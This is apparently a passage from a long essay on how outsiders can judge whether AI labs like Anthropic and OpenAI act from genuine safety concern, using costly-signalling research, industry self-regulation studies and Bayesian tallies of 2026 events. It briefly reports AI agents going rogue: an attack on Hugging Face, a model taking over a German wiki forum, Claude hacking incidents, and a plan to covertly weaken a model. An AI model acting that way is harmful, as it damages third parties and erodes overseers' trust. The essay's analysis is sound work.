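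An essay doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, though, and a company can praise strict rules in public while its lobbyists ask for weaker ones. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had written leaked in October 2026, a month before the essay. The bill's wording on state laws and liability is better evidence of what the company wants than anything Amodei published afterwards, when he knew that critics would compare the two. An outsider should give the essay more credit where the draft is just as strict, but believe the draft where it is weaker.

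Anthropic's support for SB 53 is in one respect easier to interpret than its own draft, because state senator Scott Wiener wrote that bill. Anthropic had to accept or reject a text others had shaped, including parts it might not have chosen, whereas in its own draft it could choose every duty and exemption. An outsider should therefore give Anthropic little credit for duties in the draft that match what it already does, and look for any that would force it to change, such as a 60-day wait in place of its 14-day one.

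## How well people read costly signals, and what other industries show

The four tests work only if observers weigh costs sensibly and if organizations that accept costs for a cause behave better than those that don't. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the first condition, mostly by asking people to judge essays, states and election candidates. Economists and management scholars have studied the second by looking at the later conduct of chemical companies, factories and online sellers.

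### How people judge a costly act

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described two principles that people use to explain someone's behavior. Under the discounting principle, they give less weight to one cause of an act when they can see another plausible cause. Under the augmentation principle, they give more weight to a cause when the person acted in spite of a cost or risk. So people should give less weight to concern for safety as a lab's reason for holding back if they hear that the lab is short of chips, and more weight if they hear that it is losing customers by holding back.

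Both principles agree with Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, news of a chip shortage lowered the outsider's confidence in the lab from 63 to 36 percent. Kelley's principles give the direction of that change but not its size, and people often change their minds too little. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read an essay about Fidel Castro and rate the writer's real attitude to him on a scale from 10 to 70. When the students thought the writer had chosen which side to argue, their ratings for pro-Castro and anti-Castro essays were about 42 points apart. When they knew somebody else had assigned the side, the ratings were still about 21 points apart, even though the essay was then almost no evidence of the writer's attitude. People who know that the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable in June 2026 may likewise give the company some credit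 for caution.

In real crises, a costly signal nearly always comes with other actions, so its own effect is hard to isolate. *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016) therefore uses an experiment. Participants with more resolve were more likely to pay an extra cost, as signaling theory predicts, but the participants who saw them pay did not respond as it predicts.

If the public misreads labs just as badly, a concerned lab may lose out by holding back and get little credit for it. But a commercial lab then has less reason to copy that restraint, as with any restraint that gets little publicity.

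In other experiments, observers read costly signals better. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying hands, sinking costs, and leader attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's Knesset and the public. Both groups saw a state as more resolved when it sank costs or tied its hands. Potter and Gray (2008), in *Does Costly Signaling Matter*, worked with an election candidate who let them vary how costly his contact with voters was, and found that costlier contact affected both turnout and vote choice. Quek has since described the evidence as mixed and added that policymakers rarely mention sunk costs when they explain their own signals.

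The Knesset members differed widely in how credible they found the same signal. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained the differences, while their military and political experience did not. People who judge AI labs may likewise be influenced more by their general opinion of the industry than by their expertise. If two of them disagree about how likely a commercially motivated lab would be to show the same restraint, they can at least argue from evidence, such as how busy the lab's chips were.

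Acts of restraint may be especially hard to believe. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents saw credible evidence of hostility when another state mobilized a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the state removed even a large part. Kim calls this a negativity bias, though some of the doubt is reasonable, since a state can redeploy the troops later and a hostile one may want its adversaries to relax.

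A lab deciding whether to match a competitor's pause is in much the same position as Kim's respondents. If it reacts as they did, it will treat a small acceleration as proof of a race and a long pause as a trick, and the labs may fail to slow down together even if they all want to. But the comparison is imperfect, because companies differ from armies and a lab's managers know far more about their rivals' business than a survey respondent knows about a foreign state.

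### Charity on eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay have more practice at reading signals, and economists can check whether those buyers trusted the right sellers. Since 2003, eBay has let sellers pledge between 10 and 100 percent of an item's price to charity. The site collects the donation, so buyers know that the seller will pay.

*Charity as a substitute for reputation* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2012) compares more than 160,000 listings from 5,015 sellers who had offered the same item both with and without a donation to charity. The listings were matched by seller, title and starting price. On average, a donation raised the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points, from a base of about 33 percent, and raised the highest bid by 4 percent. For sellers with fewer than 30 points of customer feedback, it raised the chance of a sale by 38.5 percentage points and the highest bid by about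 17 percent. For the most experienced sellers, the effects were less than a quarter as large.

Buyers apparently used charity as a substitute for a track record. If people judge labs the same way, M is largest for a young, little-known company, such as Anthropic in 2022, and smaller for a company with a long record.

The extra sales and higher prices did not cover the donations, even for new sellers. In the terms used for labs, N was positive, so a seller who cared only about profit had no reason to donate. The sellers who donated also behaved better. In a sample of over 2.7 million sales, about 1.1 percent led to an unresolved dispute that the buyer had probably started. Sellers who attached a donation to everything they sold had about 40 percent fewer of these disputes than those who rarely donated.

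This is good evidence that a costly signal can predict conduct in a different area, since giving to charity has nothing to do with packing a parcel carefully. But the most charitable sellers still had about 60 percent as many disputes as the others. A difference of that size is useful when choosing a seller, but it would do little to reassure someone relying on a lab to prevent a catastrophe.

For a time, sellers could also promise a donation in a listing's title without using eBay's program. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2018) studied these unverified promises, using listings from March 2005 to May 2006. Listings with a verified donation were 7 percentage points more likely to sell than comparable ordinary listings, while those with an unverified promise were 13 points less likely.

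The penalty came almost entirely from the weeks after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when both kinds of listing multiplied. The chance of selling an item with an unverified promise then fell by 31 percentage points. Those that did sell fetched about 14 percent more than ordinary items, presumably because a few trusting buyers believed the promise. Most buyers were right to stay away, because sellers who made unverified promises had worse ratings than those who used the official program. They had also been on the site longer, so they weren't beginners who didn't know about the program.

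So once people can verify a promise, an unverified one, which anyone can make, may count against whoever makes it. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI labs' customers reason like eBay's, this should make them more suspicious of a rival lab that announces a pause and lets nobody check. But eBay handled the money itself, which is a more complete check than any evaluator has on a lab, and its buyers could easily find another seller.

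### A safety program without inspectors

The chemical industry offers a closer parallel to labs' safety policies. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's US trade association created Responsible Care, a program with ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, and required all its members to join.

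The program called for companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no requirement for an outside check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so by the time of the first large study.

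In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the program, and members did not improve faster than other companies. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of the usual variation between companies in a year. In models that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was not statistically significant. The study is strong evidence against a large benefit, but only weak evidence that the program made members worse. Members may also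 have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox suggest that the program worked as a "smoke screen". Without it, each company would have responded to public anger in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Instead, careless and careful companies could point to the same membership, which signaling theory calls pooling. A safety code that every AI lab signs could have the same effect, especially if it requires procedures but sets no standard for their results.

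The nuclear power industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. It has twice given its findings on a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the institute had fewer companies to watch, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the regulator could punish offenders. AI labs are also few, but they compete fiercely and have no comparable regulator.

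By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited the research with helping the program improve. Publishing a test can therefore improve companies' conduct, even if they also learn how to pass it.

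### A standard with auditors

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it requires plans and procedures but not evidence that a company pollutes less, and it admits companies with poor records. But an outside auditor normally checks certified facilities every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

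Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 had joined a voluntary environmental program by the end of 2001. They measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent violating clean-air rules. They estimated that joining reduced that time by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 percent, a difference of only about 4 days a year. The rest of the estimate comes from correcting for which facilities became certified. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to do so, and according to the model, the certified facilities would have done worse than average without certification. That is plausible, but a skeptic could reasonably put the benefit well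 below 25 days.

The contrast with Responsible Care suggests that audits matter, and managers and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that the audits discouraged deliberate shirking. But one study measured emissions and the other measured compliance with the law. Prakash and Potoski narrow that gap in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), where they find that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average. The programs still differed in their members, industries and years, and nobody assigned audits at random, so another difference between the programs could explain the results.

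Even if the audits did help, they worked alongside government regulation. Government inspectors visited the facilities in the study about once a year on average, and Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would work if regulations were weaker. METR's staff at Anthropic can check whether the company follows its own rules, as ISO auditors do, but most of those rules aren't backed by inspectors or fines.

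### Scoring AI companies' promises

Researchers have begun to grade AI companies on their promises too. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House, beginning in 2023. They wrote detailed criteria for each commitment and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

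Such a score measures what a company discloses, which may not match what it does. A lab with excellent security has some reason to keep the details from thieves, so a zero could mean that it neglects security or that it keeps its precautions secret. A company with a large communications staff can also raise its score by describing work it was already doing.

Rankings also depend on the criteria. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies on much more than the White House commitments. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C. Neither ranking measures motive. A commercial lab would keep most promises that cost it little, so an outsider who wants to learn a lab's type should look at its score on the few that were costly to keep.

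### How companies adapt to a known test

Companies that know how outsiders will judge them can make themselves look good without saying anything false. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. They cite a US government program in which electric utilities could report the results of individual projects. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but their total emissions rose, while utilities outside the program reduced theirs.

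Punishing companies that publish only their good results is only partly effective. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities that may each turn out well or badly. Its manager may or may not know each result, and investors can't tell which results he knows. If he knows of one good result and one bad, he can publish both, publish only the good one, or say nothing. Activists sometimes catch and punish companies that publish only the good one. If the expected penalty is larger than the most he could gain by hiding the bad result, he will either publish both or say nothing.

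He then has to choose between publishing both and saying nothing. Suppose he has an even chance of knowing each result. If the company's activities turn out well 80 percent of the time, investors who hear nothing will expect about 1.3 good results out of two, because he may simply not know them yet. Publishing both would show only one good result, so he says nothing. If the activities turn out well only half the time, investors who hear nothing will expect about 0.7 good results, so he publishes both. The threat of punishment therefore leads him to disclose more if the company is worse and less if it is better.

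If outsiders attack every selective safety report, some of the more careful labs may similarly stop publishing. Outsiders would do better to make it widely known which tests a lab has run. In the model, silence helps the manager only because he might not know his results. As investors become certain that he does, they take silence as bad news, and he does best to publish everything. A law that required labs to run a fixed list of tests would have this effect even if publishing the results stayed voluntary, and so would evaluators who could report which tests a lab had run.

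Public attention helps too. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) summarizes a global study of companies' environmental reports, which found that scrutiny from campaigners and others affects how selectively companies report. The largest AI labs get plenty of scrutiny, but so do oil companies, and Lyon, who once expected greenwashing to decline, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that greenwashing had exploded in recent years (*Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*).

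### Which test is easiest to game

The publicity test is probably the easiest of the four to game. A lab that wants to look as if it isn't advertising its restraint can pass the story to a reporter and ask not to be named. The lab gives up almost nothing by doing this, and outsiders can rarely tell an arranged leak from a real one.

Advance commitments are nearly as easy to imitate, as Responsible Care showed, but a careful reader can spot vague wording and missing penalties. A lab can also exaggerate the revenue it gave up, though it takes a legal risk if it does so in documents for investors.

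Restraint would be hardest to fake if it lasted after rivals released their own models, because customers who leave may not come back. But a lab could choose to hold back a model in a market where it had few customers to lose.

A lab can game any of the tests by choosing which cases outsiders see. The utilities could not have misled anyone if they had been required to report their total emissions. The equivalent for a lab would be a list of every large model it had trained, with the dates it finished and released each one and any objections from its safety staff.

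Outsiders also have far fewer labs to study than King and Lenox had chemical companies, too few for reliable averages. An average over thousands of eBay sellers shows that costly signals can work, but not whether a particular lab is an exception. Because there are only a handful of labs, though, someone can examine each lab's decisions individually.

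## Testing a whole record: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In one week of February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes and also dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called the refusal admirable, but noted that the headlines about it had drawn attention away from the dropped promise. Someone who heard about only one of these acts could easily have misjudged the company, so a lab's record over a longer period is a better basis for judging it.

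An outsider should choose the period before looking at the acts. In October 2026 Dario Amodei defended Anthropic with a list of things it had done in "the last year". Two of them, its support for California's SB 53 and its ban on Chinese-owned customers, date from September 2025, a few weeks before that year began. A critic who extended the period back five months could add that Anthropic narrowed a security standard days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

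She also has to search as hard for acts that count against a lab as for acts that count in its favor, because the lab itself will mostly announce the favorable ones.

### Why related acts count only once

Suppose a lab holds back three models in a year. For each one, the outsider thinks a concerned lab would have held it back with probability 0.8 and a commercial lab with probability 0.4, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If she multiplies the three ratios to get 8, her confidence that the lab is concerned rises from 30 percent to 77 percent.

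Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the acts are independent, which means that, for a lab of a given type, one act doesn't make the others more probable. Suppose a commercial lab holds back models only when it is short of chips, and that a shortage has probability 0.4 and lasts all year. The lab then holds back all three models with probability 0.4, and otherwise none. Suppose a concerned lab's choices are linked in the same way, so that it holds back all three with probability 0.8. The ratio is still 2 for each act, but it is also only 2 for all three together. Out of 100 labs, 24 concerned ones and 28 commercial ones would hold back every model, so her confidence should rise only to 46 percent.

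Most related acts are less closely linked than this. For each new act, she should ask how likely each type of lab was to do it, given what the lab had already done. If a commercial lab has withheld two models for lack of chips, it will almost certainly withhold a third, so the third withholding adds almost no evidence.

Critics can make the same mistake. If four acts each have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, multiplying the ratios lowers her confidence from 30 percent to 9 percent. But if all four acts follow from a single decision, they count as one piece of evidence, and her confidence should fall only to 23 percent.

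### Two lists of nine

Amodei published his list in reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Their argument began with Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team defended the draft, and on October 19 Calvin wrote that the company was still not engaging with the central issue. He listed nine of its acts that he thought did not fit well with its professed concern for safety. Two days later, Amodei replied in a long post on X. He thanked Calvin, conceded some mistakes, and listed nine other acts that he said had helped safety at a high commercial cost.

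The four tests apply directly to Amodei's list. For Calvin's list, an outsider has to ask how much Anthropic would have lost by acting differently. If it would have lost a lot, even a lab concerned about safety might have done the same, so the act is weak evidence against Anthropic; if it would have lost little, the evidence is stronger.

In the table, + means a test's result makes concern more likely, − means it makes concern less likely, 0 means it makes little difference or the test doesn't apply, and ? means there are too few facts to judge.

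| Act | Lost revenue | Persistence despite rivals | Publicity | Advance commitment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Amodei's list* | | | | | |
| Supporting SB 53 | ? | 0 | 0 | + | Anthropic already did most of what the law requires, and the political cost is unknown. But it can't repeal the law by itself. |
| Strict biology filters | + | + | + | + | Scientists complain and rivals exploit the complaints. A chip shortage doesn't explain the filters. |
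| Withholding Mythos | ? | ? | − | 0 | A chip shortage may have made the delay free, and the announcement advertised the model. |
| Essay calling for regulation | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | An essay costs little and binds nobody. |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | + | + | ? | 0 | Anthropic risked far more than one contract. It won customers, but couldn't have counted on that. |
| Supporting export controls on chips | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | The controls also hold back Chinese competitors, but Anthropic kept supporting them when OpenAI stopped. |
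| Refusing Chinese-owned customers | + | ? | 0 | 0 | Anthropic gave up sales, but the ban also makes its models harder to copy. |
| Detailed safety reports | ? | 0 | 0 | + | Anthropic promised regular risk reports in advance. They also advertise its models. |
| Giving 5% of stock to a public benefit fund | ? | 0 | − | ? | The gift may be worth tens of billions of dollars, but it delays no model, and much depends on who controls the fund. |
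| *Calvin's list* | | | | | |
| In-house chip design team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The team is small, and either type of lab would want cheaper chips. |
| $500 billion in computing deals | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | Any lab that competes needs chips, but fixed payments make it more expensive to hold back later. |
| Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | ? | ? | 0 | 0 | Anthropic has kept secret most of the best evidence about how much this speeds up its research. |
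| Heavy spending on faster AI research | ? | ? | 0 | 0 | Stopping alone could be very expensive, but outsiders can't tell how expensive. |
| Dropping the promise to pause | ? | − | 0 | − | Anthropic cited its competitors, and acted before the promise could bind it. It did so openly. |
| Legal compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | ? | 0 | 0 | − | The framework omits an important danger, though a cautious lawyer would advise any company to promise no more than the law requires. |
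| Letter to Congress playing down Claude's hacking incidents | − | 0 | − | 0 | Candor would have been cheap, and the letter protected Anthropic's image. It later backed away from the letter. |
| Comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | The comment suggests that Anthropic won't accept falling behind, but commits it to nothing. |
| Draft federal bill | − | 0 | − | − | Anthropic could have asked for stricter rules at little cost. It wrote the draft for a few congressional offices, not to impress the public. |

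Some of these entries rest on facts that became public only recently. In February 2026, as part of its commitment to its biology filters, Anthropic promised that by January 2027 it would build its own method of finding ways past them, at least as effective as all the outsiders it pays to look. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was specific enough that failure would have been embarrassing.

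Anthropic's record on Mythos may improve. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, as Constantin noted. Anthropic still offers later versions of Mythos only to vetted users. If customers begin to leave for models like GLM-5.3 and Anthropic keeps its limits, it will have passed the second test much more clearly than it did in the spring.

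The Pentagon dispute already offers some evidence of persistence. The contract Anthropic refused was worth $200 million, according to 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that Google signed its own deal with the Pentagon about two months after the refusal. Anthropic still didn't give way.

Supporting regulation has also hurt Anthropic politically, though nobody can measure how much. When Amodei argued for government oversight in August 2026, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused him of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. Sacks said this would hobble American companies (Fortune, 2026). A lab that wanted only to please the administration would not have argued for oversight.

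Calvin's most alarming entries are his weakest evidence. Anthropic's chip team has 15 people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and finds that it is growing faster than OpenAI's. But that total includes the chips that serve customers, and a lab of either type would have to spend heavily to stay among the leaders.

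The figure of 26 percent comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. If critics treat the disclosure itself as a sign of indifference, labs will stop disclosing. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on the subject make it harder to tell what the figure implies about danger. Even Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret the evidence that METR saw.

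The letter and the draft bill are smaller matters, but they count for more, because Anthropic could have been candid with Congress and asked for a stricter law without giving up any of its lead. Anthropic defended the draft by saying it wanted courts to be able to block a dangerous model quickly, with safeguards against abuse of that power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it. He thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests first. The company's worry about abuse is reasonable after the government abruptly shut down Fable in June, so the draft is not conclusive either.

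### Adding up the two lists

Many of the 18 acts share a cause. The biology filters and the Mythos restrictions come from Anthropic's policy on misuse, and the two entries about China come from its view of that country. SB 53, the essay and the safety reports reflect its support for rules it already mostly follows. On Calvin's list, the first four entries follow from the decision to compete for the lead. Anthropic dropped its promise and wrote a weak compliance framework because it wanted flexibility, and the last three entries concern how it deals with Washington.

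The next table gives each group one likelihood ratio. It leaves out the stock gift because too little is known about it. The ratios are guesses, and only the one for flexibility is based on an earlier estimate, which was for the withdrawn promise to pause (0.5 / 0.9).

| Group of acts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1.6 |
| Policy on China | 1.2 |
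| Support for rules and reporting | 1.2 |
| Competing for the lead | 0.9 |
| Wanting flexibility | 0.56 |
| Dealings with Washington | 0.6 |

An outsider who starts at 30 percent ends at 66 percent if she reads only Amodei's list, 11 percent if she reads only Calvin's, and 37 percent if she reads both. If she reads both and gives the Pentagon dispute a ratio of 4 instead of 2, she ends at 54 percent. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic may therefore result from how people interpret one or two episodes.

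Both men chose their examples to make a case, so she should also look for acts that neither listed. One such act is Anthropic's plan in June to secretly make Fable worse at helping develop rival models. She can't add decisions that never became public, and those could matter more than anything on either list.

### Can a critic explain away anything?

Amodei pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. But the critic also has to show that the motive would make a commercial lab likely to act that way. A commercial lab that wanted to please Washington would be fairly likely to ban Chinese-owned customers, but not likely to defy the Pentagon.

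Someone who believes that Anthropic cares only about profit needs a selfish explanation for every sacrifice on the list. If she has nine separate explanations, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all nine are right is only 4 percent. Her view is more likely to be right if one motive can explain several acts.

The share sale could be such a motive. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called on the leading labs to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days earlier. Fudan University also reads Amodei's essay on regulation as a way to tell investors that Anthropic is ahead of other companies in complying with future laws. The sale could explain the essay, the reports and the support for SB 53. But it explains the Pentagon dispute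 badly, because a company preparing to sell shares would normally avoid a public fight with the federal government.

Amodei's defense has the same kind of weakness, because a company can find an innocent explanation for any act that looks bad. He called Calvin's first four entries ordinary business that predated his September essay on slowing down. He said Anthropic had weakened its commitments because it needed flexibility, and that it could have handled the last three entries better.

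"Ordinary business" is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but Anthropic deserves no credit for doing what any commercial lab does. The dates are a poor excuse, because Anthropic had professed concern about AI since its founding and had called for a slowdown in June, three months before Amodei's essay.

### The race to the top

Amodei's other general reply is that competing at the frontier is itself a safety strategy, which he calls the "race to the top". A lab with a leading model can show that careful practices are compatible with success. Other companies then copy its safety techniques, adopt its practices to hire the same people, and face a public that knows more about the risks. In Amodei's view, Anthropic can therefore make AI less dangerous than it would be without the company.

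If he is right, holding back does some harm as well as good. In the earlier example, a release would do $100 million of harm, holding back has a net cost of $20 million, and a concerned lab gives harm to others a weight of 0.6. Suppose that releasing the model also keeps the lab in front, and that its influence over rivals then prevents $80 million of harm elsewhere. Holding back would then avoid a net $20 million of harm, which the concerned lab values at $12 million. That is less than the cost of holding back, so the concerned lab releases the model, as the commercial lab does. The fact that Anthropic didn't hold back therefore doesn't prove that it is unconcerned.

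But the same reasoning makes Anthropic's concern hard to disprove. Holding a model back counts as being careful, and releasing it counts as gaining influence that Anthropic will use to make others careful. Either choice is evidence of concern only if a concerned lab is more likely to make it than a commercial lab. Suppose both kinds of lab would release a certain model with probability 0.8. Both would then hold it back with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whichever choice Anthropic makes. Amodei can't use the race to the top to excuse every release and then take full credit when Anthropic holds back in a similar situation.

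How much this matters depends on what a lab loses by coming second. In a footnote, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Suppose a lab in second place keeps three quarters of its influence. In the example, holding back then gives up only $20 million of prevented harm and on balance avoids $80 million of harm. The concerned lab values that at $48 million, more than the $20 million cost, so it holds back. The footnote is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comment that nobody can do safety from second place.

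Anthropic can't use the strategy to excuse carelessness that doesn't help it stay ahead. An outsider can therefore learn most from choices that don't reduce its lead, such as how candidly it describes its accidents and how strict a law it asks for in private, and its record on those is mixed.

She can also check whether other companies copy Anthropic's good practices. OpenAI brought in embedded assessors a few weeks after Anthropic did, and a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps. But public anger about rogue AI agents might have pushed OpenAI to accept assessors even without Anthropic's example. Bad practices spread too, as when OpenAI added an exception for careless rivals six months after Anthropic wrote a similar one.

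Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Outsiders could test this claim if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change its mind. At present, only the company can know whether the condition has been met.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives a mixed verdict. He doesn't think any of the decisions Amodei listed was a "nefarious scheme", and accepts that they had substantial costs. In December Mowshowitz summed up the record by saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a high short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision, right or wrong, for reasons outsiders can't easily see. He also objects to the race to the top itself, because a company that races for capability to set an example encourages others to race as well, and he thinks the example Anthropic sets is still far from good enough.

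That is close to what the table shows. The forced decisions are the hardest for an outsider to interpret, because they can make a lab look better or worse than it is.

### OpenAI over the same year

Nobody has drawn up a pair of lists like these for OpenAI, so an outsider has to compile them, mostly from the company's announcements. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI twice paused training, slowed the development of Astra, expanded its monitoring, and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra.

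Most of this restraint followed accidents with OpenAI's own agents, beginning with the attack on Hugging Face, so it is less impressive than it looks. A commercial lab would also have become more cautious after an embarrassing attack on another company. If she gives the cancellation a ratio of 1.8, as before, and each of the pauses and the slowdown a ratio of 1.5, multiplying all four ratios raises her estimate from 30 percent to 72 percent. If she counts the whole run once, at 1.8, her estimate rises to 44 percent.

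OpenAI does best on the fourth test. Its safety rules of April 2025 set out what it would do if a model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and in August 2026 it applied them to Astra, one of its most valuable projects. Anthropic had loosened its own rules six months earlier. This comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because its rules already allowed for careless rivals and it is now rewriting them.

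Two of OpenAI's actions seem to count against it. The company took weeks to disclose that one of its models had taken over a German wiki forum, though it had little to lose by disclosing this sooner. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls. Dropping that support is weaker evidence than it seems, because the controls hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors, so a company that cared only about profit might have kept supporting them.

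The same sacrifice may hurt OpenAI more. 虎嗅网 cites estimates that in the second quarter OpenAI's operating loss was about as large as its revenue, while Anthropic was heading for its first quarterly operating profit, of more than $1 billion. A company losing that much money has more reason to release whatever it can sell. But OpenAI was so short of chips in September that a pause in training may have saved it money.

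### Whether to go public

In September 2026 the two companies seemed to make opposite choices about going public. On September 11 OpenAI's Sam Altman ruled out a share sale that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The next day Amodei published his essay on slowing down, while Anthropic continued to prepare to go public.

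Dave Karpf believes that Amodei's concern for safety is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". By that standard, OpenAI looks more worried than Anthropic.

OpenAI, however, had been leaning toward a delay since June, for reasons unrelated to safety. 凤凰网's *SpaceX IPO后股价动荡 OpenAI倾向于推迟至明年上市* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report based on three people who took part in the company's discussions. SpaceX had just gone public, and its shares had fallen from a high of $202 to $153. OpenAI's advisers warned that small investors might not be eager to buy OpenAI's shares either. They told Altman he could wait until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion or go public sooner at a lower price, and he refused to consider the lower price. Dina (2026) gave the same explanation in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

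OpenAI could also afford to wait. Earlier in the year it had raised $122 billion from private investors at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to 杨 in *万亿美元估值撞上SpaceX大跌*. The market was still unsettled in September. Altman may have been sincere about safety, and the rogue agents may have turned a likely delay into a certain one. But OpenAI would probably have waited anyway, so most of the delay counts as commercially convenient. If a concerned lab would have waited with probability 0.9 and a commercial lab with probability 0.75, news of the delay should raise an outsider's confidence that OpenAI is a concerned lab from 30 percent to 34 percent.

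Karpf's objection is stronger on Anthropic's need for money than the company's defenders may like. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised, so it didn't need more immediately. But it had committed to spending several times as much on computing power, and a lab that believes in the race to the top has to keep spending to stay among the leaders.

It is also unclear what harm a delay would have prevented. Selling shares doesn't release a model, and although it may pressure managers to release more of them, Anthropic's founders have kept enough control to resist their shareholders. According to 虎嗅网, people familiar with the company's thinking argued that going public was consistent with its safety commitments because it would bring stricter disclosure and more outside scrutiny. This argument is convenient for the company, but outsiders did learn a good deal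 from the prospectus.

A commercial lab in Anthropic's position would have gone ahead with a probability of perhaps 0.95, and a concerned lab with a probability of perhaps 0.8. The decision should lower an outsider's confidence that Anthropic is a concerned lab only from 30 percent to about 27. Karpf is right that Amodei didn't put safety above everything else, but a lab can care a good deal about harm to others and still decide that delaying a share sale would do little to prevent it.

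## From a lab's motive to its estimate of the risk

A rival convinced that a lab held back out of concern for safety still has to decide whether to hold back too, and for that it needs to know how dangerous the models are. A lab that holds back out of concern must expect some harm, and it may have seen evidence that the rival hasn't. If the lab held back because it lacked chips, its decision reveals nothing about danger.

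### The most optimistic lab decides

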